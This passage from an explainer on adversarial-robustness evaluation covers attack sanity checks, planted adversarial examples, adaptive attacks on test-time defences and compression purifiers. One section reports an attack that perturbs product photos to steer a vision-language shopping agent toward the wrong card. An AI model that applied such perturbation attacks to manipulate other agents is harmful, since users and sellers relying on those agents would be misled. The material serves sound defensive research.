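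Norm and LPIPS limits are both substitutes for the requirement that a person should still see the same thing. A norm is easy to compute and gives everyone the same result, but it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. LPIPS is meant to account for that, but its result depends on the network it uses, which has flaws that an attack could exploit. Kassis and colleagues took their threshold from earlier work and support it with sample images. They acknowledge that too loose a limit would count visibly altered pictures as successes. A study with human viewers, along with the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes of the final changes, would make the comparison much stronger.

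How much the result matters depends on what the developer claims. Croce and colleagues list testing a defence outside the threat model used for its training among the faults of the DEEPSEC benchmark. That objection applies to a network trained and advertised for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, but not to a purifier that developers promote for attacks it has never seen, because a low-frequency attack is one of those.

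## How can a tester tell a failed attack from a successful defence?

A robust defence and a weak attack can produce the same high accuracy, so the tester needs separate evidence that the attack worked properly. Random trials can't provide that evidence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

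### Checks on the attack

A few simple experiments expose many broken attacks:

| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Raise ε in stages | Accuracy never rises, and nears zero when the budget is unlimited | Something other than the budget is stopping the attack |
| Add steps and restarts | Accuracy hardly changes | The attack stopped too early |
| Record the loss at every step | The loss rises | If flat, the gradient is zero or the steps are tiny; if erratic, the gradient is noisy or the steps are too large |
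| Compare checkpointed and ordinary gradients on a shortened purifier | They agree apart from rounding | The gradient code has a fault |
| Replace the gradient with random numbers | The attack becomes much weaker | The real gradient was no better than noise |

The budget check works because a larger budget allows every change a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε. With no limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, which an accurate classifier would label "dog". A budget of 128/255 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, which reduces any classifier to about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. If accuracy under PGD stays well above 10% at that budget, PGD is a weaker attack than turning the images grey, which requires no gradient.

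Passing the check is weaker evidence, because when ε is very large, even an attack with a poor gradient may find a change that ruins the image. The same attack may miss most adversarial examples at 8/255.

The step check can't detect an attack that fails because its gradient is zero, since taking more steps doesn't change the model's accuracy. The tester therefore also has to check whether the loss rises. With a random purifier, a small rise may be only noise, even after averaging over several runs.

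Matching gradients show that the code is correct, but not that the gradient is useful. In Du and colleagues' tests, the energy-based purifier with its original, non-smooth activations had exact gradients that carried no information about how the purifier responds to small changes.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) turns such checks into automatic measurements. It separates failures caused by the loss landscape, such as misleading gradients, from failures of the attack's optimisation. One indicator equals 1 if an earlier image fooled the system but the attack's last image did not. The PGD code in four widely used libraries could fail in this way. AutoAttack had a related fault, because it returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example. That does no harm when the tester attacks the defended system directly, but it can ruin a transfer test, in which the tester attacks one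 system and submits the images to another.

### Planting adversarial examples

These checks look for symptoms of a weak attack. A more direct test is to give the attack a problem that is known to have a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by modifying the defended network so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget. For each image x, their test works as follows:

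1. Sample some points well inside the budget, at a distance of less than ξε from x, where ξ is between 0 and 1. Sample others exactly at distance ε.
2. Run all the points, and x itself, through every layer of the network except the last, and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer that answers 0 for x and the inner points and 1 for the points at distance ε.
4. If the new layer classifies all of them correctly, attack x with the original attack and its original settings. If it doesn't, skip the image.

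The points at distance ε are now adversarial examples for x. Most of the original network is unchanged, so whatever obstructed the attack before will probably obstruct it again. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, since some attacks fail only when logits are very large or very small.

A perfect split is usually possible because a network produces so many features. A WideResNet-28-10 has 640 in its last hidden layer, and a linear layer can split up to 641 points into any two groups, as long as the points are affinely independent. But if the defence removes every change within the budget, all the points have the same features, so no linear layer can separate them and the test cannot plant anything.

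The tester also runs a random attack, with about as many tries as the real attack has queries, to check that the problem is not too easy. If adversarial examples fill 1% of the allowed region, 200 random tries will find at least one 87% of the time. Success on such a problem is weak evidence that a 200-step PGD attack works.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations had been too weak. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks. The test missed two weak evaluations, so passing it doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. An evaluation that fails the test gives no reason to trust the defence, but the defence may still be robust.

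Defences that try to detect and reject adversarial images also get an inverted test, in which the attack must find an image that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the normal test by luck, but it is unlikely to pass the inverted one.

A purifier would count as part of the unchanged network. If the purifier is random, the features vary between runs, so a planted example that works once may not work again. The tester would have to fix the noise or train the new layer on features from many runs.

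### Tailored attacks

A standard attack may pass every check and still be wrong for a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues say the tester should build a tailored attack after the developer has completely specified the defence. If the developer then changes the defence, the attack must account for the change. They compare a final adaptive attack to the final evaluation of a model on its test data.

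*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how to build an adaptive attack. The researchers read each defence's paper for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable, then studied the source code for more. In most cases they wrote a new loss function on which gradient descent could succeed, chose a way to minimise it, and revised both after each failed attempt. They attacked 13 defences, all of which were breakable according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

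Part of this work can be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts to suit each defence. On 10 of 24 defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. However, such a program can only combine techniques that someone has already supplied.

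The tailored attacker should know how the defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum". It allows a defender to keep a secret only if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output doesn't, because an attacker could work it out by subtraction.

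Indirect evidence of robustness cannot replace testing with a strong attack. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence had gradients that looked meaningful to people, as one might expect of a robust network, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence had very little robustness.

### Nine defences that adapt at test time

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure on each incoming image. Some change the image, as purifiers do, and others change the network's internal signals. A static model, by contrast, treats every image in the same fixed way. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the budget was 2/255.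 Running time is relative to the underlying static model:

| Defence | What it does with each image | Running time | Reported | Re-tested | Static model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes its features through a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the network's internal signals | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| HD | Changes it to raise the loss summed over all labels | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
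| Anti-adversary | Changes it to raise the classifier's confidence | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| SOAP | Changes it until two altered copies get similar outputs | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | Changes it to look clean to a second network | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-Purifier | Changes it to look unattacked to a detector | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purifier | Changes it to reduce a loss learned without labels | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
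| ADP | Adds noise and denoises | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

(The 34.5% for closed-loop control is the re-testers' own reproduction of the original test. Its developers had reported about 50%.)

Five of the defences used a static model that was already robust, and none made it more robust. Four lowered its accuracy, though in three cases by only one or two points, which could be chance. The other four defences started from models with little or no robustness. ADP helped its classifier most, but the resulting accuracy of 33.7% is far below what an adversarially trained network achieves without the extra running time.

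The ADP result also suggests that APGD can work against random purifiers. Lee and Kim's AutoAttack left ADP with 59.53% accuracy, far above their PGD result. Croce and colleagues reached 33.7% with only ten APGD steps, but they averaged each gradient over 200 runs of the defence instead of 20. The difference between the two APGD results therefore probably comes from noisy gradients or the choice of final image rather than a basic weakness in the algorithm.

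Several of the original evaluations contained warning signs:

- **A one-step attack beat PGD.** SOAP's developers often found FGSM stronger than PGD, although PGD can take many steps. The re-test used up to 1,000 steps and averaged the gradient over the purifier's intermediate images.
- **AutoAttack was weaker than simpler attacks.** The contrastive purifier kept 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.83% under a Carlini–Wagner attack. Its developers had made the images on the static model and transferred them, so most of the "AutoAttack" images were unaltered originals. The same mistake made SODEF look better than its static model. Transferring high-loss images from failed attacks lowered its accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%.
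- **Another network's adversarial examples worked better.** Images made on ATLD+'s own static model did less damage to the defence than images made on a different network, which suggested that the static model's gradients were misleading.
- **An attack did almost nothing, even without the defence.** The anti-adversary's developers ran an attack that reads only the predicted label. It left both the defended and static models at 86.0%, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. RayS, a similar attack, reduced both to 66.6% with 10,000 queries.

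The anti-adversary could hardly have made the classifier more robust, because it only increases the classifier's confidence in whatever label it already prefers. Apart from numerical errors, the defended system predicts the same labels as the static model, but its scores are less useful to an attacker.

Croce and colleagues add six recommendations to the 2019 guidelines:

1. Transfer attacks from the static model and from other networks, including high-loss images that failed to fool the network they were made on.
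2. Use black-box attacks such as Square and RayS to check that the defence is more robust than its static model.
3. Attack the complete defence with strong white-box attacks where possible. APGD with several losses and restarts was reliable in most cases.
4. If gradients fail, try several BPDA approximations, including ones that use the purifier's intermediate images.
5. If the defence is random, average over its noise or fix the seed at each attack step.
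6. Build an attack for the specific defence, and expect it to do more damage than a non-adaptive one.

The static model is an especially useful reference point because, if a paper lists only the defended system's 58.4%, readers can't tell that the classifier would have done slightly better alone.

### Purifiers for an AI agent

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports both a convergence check and a budget check, but the results are harder to interpret than they first appear. The paper's agent, built on the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL-8B, has to choose a named product from five product cards on a web-shop page. The attacker changes the photo on one wrong card, by up to 64/255 per colour value, to make the agent choose that card.

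DC-4 and G@0.2 are two of the diffusion purifiers tested. DC-4 takes four denoising steps and adds extra noise where the model's attention is strongest, while G@0.2 adds the same level of noise everywhere. On 60 pages, DC-4 kept 87.5% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about the purifier and 57.5% against one who did. G@0.2 kept 85.0% and 50.8% against the same two attackers. The attacker who knew about the purifier computed exact gradients using checkpointing and took 60 steps.

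The two checks used smaller samples:

| Check | DC-4 | G@0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 steps, 20 pages | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| 180 steps and an APGD restart, same 20 pages | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Budget of 8/255, 10 pages | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Budget of 16/255, 10 pages | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Budget of 24/255, 10 pages | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Budget of 128/255, 10 pages | 30.0% | 35.0% |

G@0.2 failed the convergence check. It lost 15 points under the longer attack (95% interval 2.5 to 30), so the 60-step attack had stopped too early and the 50.8% in the main test is probably too high. The check added steps and a restart together, so it cannot show which mattered.

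DC-4 lost only 2.5 points when the attack ran for 180 steps instead of 60, but this is weak evidence that the attack had converged. The 60-step attack had left accuracy at 97.5% on those 20 pages, compared with 57.5% in the main test. The pages may have been unusually easy for the agent. Alternatively, since the main test counted the worst of several perturbations, the check may have left out some of the ones that did the damage. In either case, an attack that breaks almost nothing in either 60 or 180 steps may be stuck. Using eight noise draws per step instead of two also changed DC-4's accuracy by only 2.5 points, so gradient noise is a less likely cause.

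A tester can judge the budget check by comparing accuracy at 128/255 with the 20% that an agent would get by picking cards at random. When Lin and colleagues blanked out the photo of the correct product, accuracy fell to 21.0% without a purifier and 19.5% with DC-4, so the agent was guessing. The purified agent's 30% and 35% are above chance, but with ten pages they are too imprecise to interpret closely. Three correct answers in ten are compatible with a true accuracy from about 11% to 60%.

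The floor for this attack is zero accuracy, not chance, because an attacker could in principle steer the agent to the wrong card every time. But this attacker cannot change the correct card, so turning the wrong card's photo grey, which would defeat an ordinary classifier, does not help. Even with an unlimited budget, pasting in a genuine photo of the requested product would only make the two cards equally good, and the agent would presumably still choose correctly about half the time. To bring accuracy to zero, the attacker would need an image that the agent chooses over the real product.

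The fall at 128/255 therefore shows that the gradients were somewhat useful, but not that they were good enough at 64/255. Accuracy barely changed as the budget tripled from 8/255 to 24/255, and the check did not include 64/255, the budget in the main test. Repeating the series without a purifier would help. If accuracy again stopped near 30%, the remaining correct answers would come from the limits of the task or the attack, not from purification.

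Lin and colleagues correctly call their adaptive results upper bounds. JPEG compression kept only 8.3% under the adaptive attack, and the comparison suggests that the purifiers do make the attack harder. The purifier that looked most robust, a version of DC-4 with more noise, kept 80.8%, but it went through neither check.

### Compression that resists tailored attacks

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to some defences that compress and reconstruct the image before classifying it. It compares models designed only to stay close to the original with models also designed for realism, which fill in plausible detail so that the result looks like a natural photograph. One of the compression models, CRDR, has a setting that controls how realistic its output is.

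They attacked each defence with its own gradients and with several tailored methods. Two of these were forms of BPDA, one using the identity function and the other a network trained to imitate the compressor. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps:

| Defence | Clean | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD with the defence's gradients | BPDA, identity | BPDA, imitation network |
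|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 8.60% | 33.58% | 12.12% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. PGD using Hyperprior's own gradients did not reduce accuracy, while an attack computed without the defence reduced it by more than 50 points. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers also made almost no difference. After 400 steps, accuracy was 79.18% with the real gradient and 78.74% with the random one.

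With high-realism CRDR, by contrast, attacks using the model's own gradients lowered accuracy more than either form of BPDA, as expected if those gradients are informative. Räber and colleagues then ran two more checks for gradient masking. When they raised the budget and the number of steps, accuracy fell to 1.30% at 16/255 with 400 steps. They also measured how much the loss varied around attacked images. Its standard deviation was 0.054 for the bare classifier, 0.334 for low-realism CRDR and 0.316 for high-realism CRDR. More realism did not make the loss rougher, and they concluded that realism makes attacks harder for reasons other than gradient masking.

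Both versions of CRDR had a loss about six times as variable as the classifier's, and Räber and colleagues accept that both may mask gradients to some degree. If so, both accuracies may be too high, even if realism isn't the cause. Finding a small adversarial change can also require a much better gradient than finding a large one, so an attack's success at large budgets doesn't show that the accuracy left at small ones reflects real robustness, although Räber and colleagues argue that it does.

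One of their own attacks points to a remaining weakness. It used gradients from other realism settings against high-realism CRDR and lowered accuracy from 23.92% to 21.18%. This suggests that the defence's own gradients are not the best guide for an attack.

Ten steps were also too few. With 5,000 images, longer attacks gave these results:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
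|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

The advantage of high realism at 8/255 shrank from nearly 16 points to 5, and differences in clean accuracy don't explain the remaining gap. At 4/255 with 400 steps, the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy, while the low-realism version kept 17%. Realism therefore seems to make CRDR harder to attack, but a defence with 6.46% accuracy at 8/255 is not robust in practice.

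The longer attacks also weaken a comparison with diffusion purifiers. Räber and colleagues describe CRDR's robustness as comparable because it kept 35.88% accuracy at 4/255, close to the 38.71% that Lee and Kim measured for DiffPure. But CRDR's figure comes from a ten-step attack, and it nearly halves after 400 steps. When Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of leading adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, it lowered accuracy in every case.
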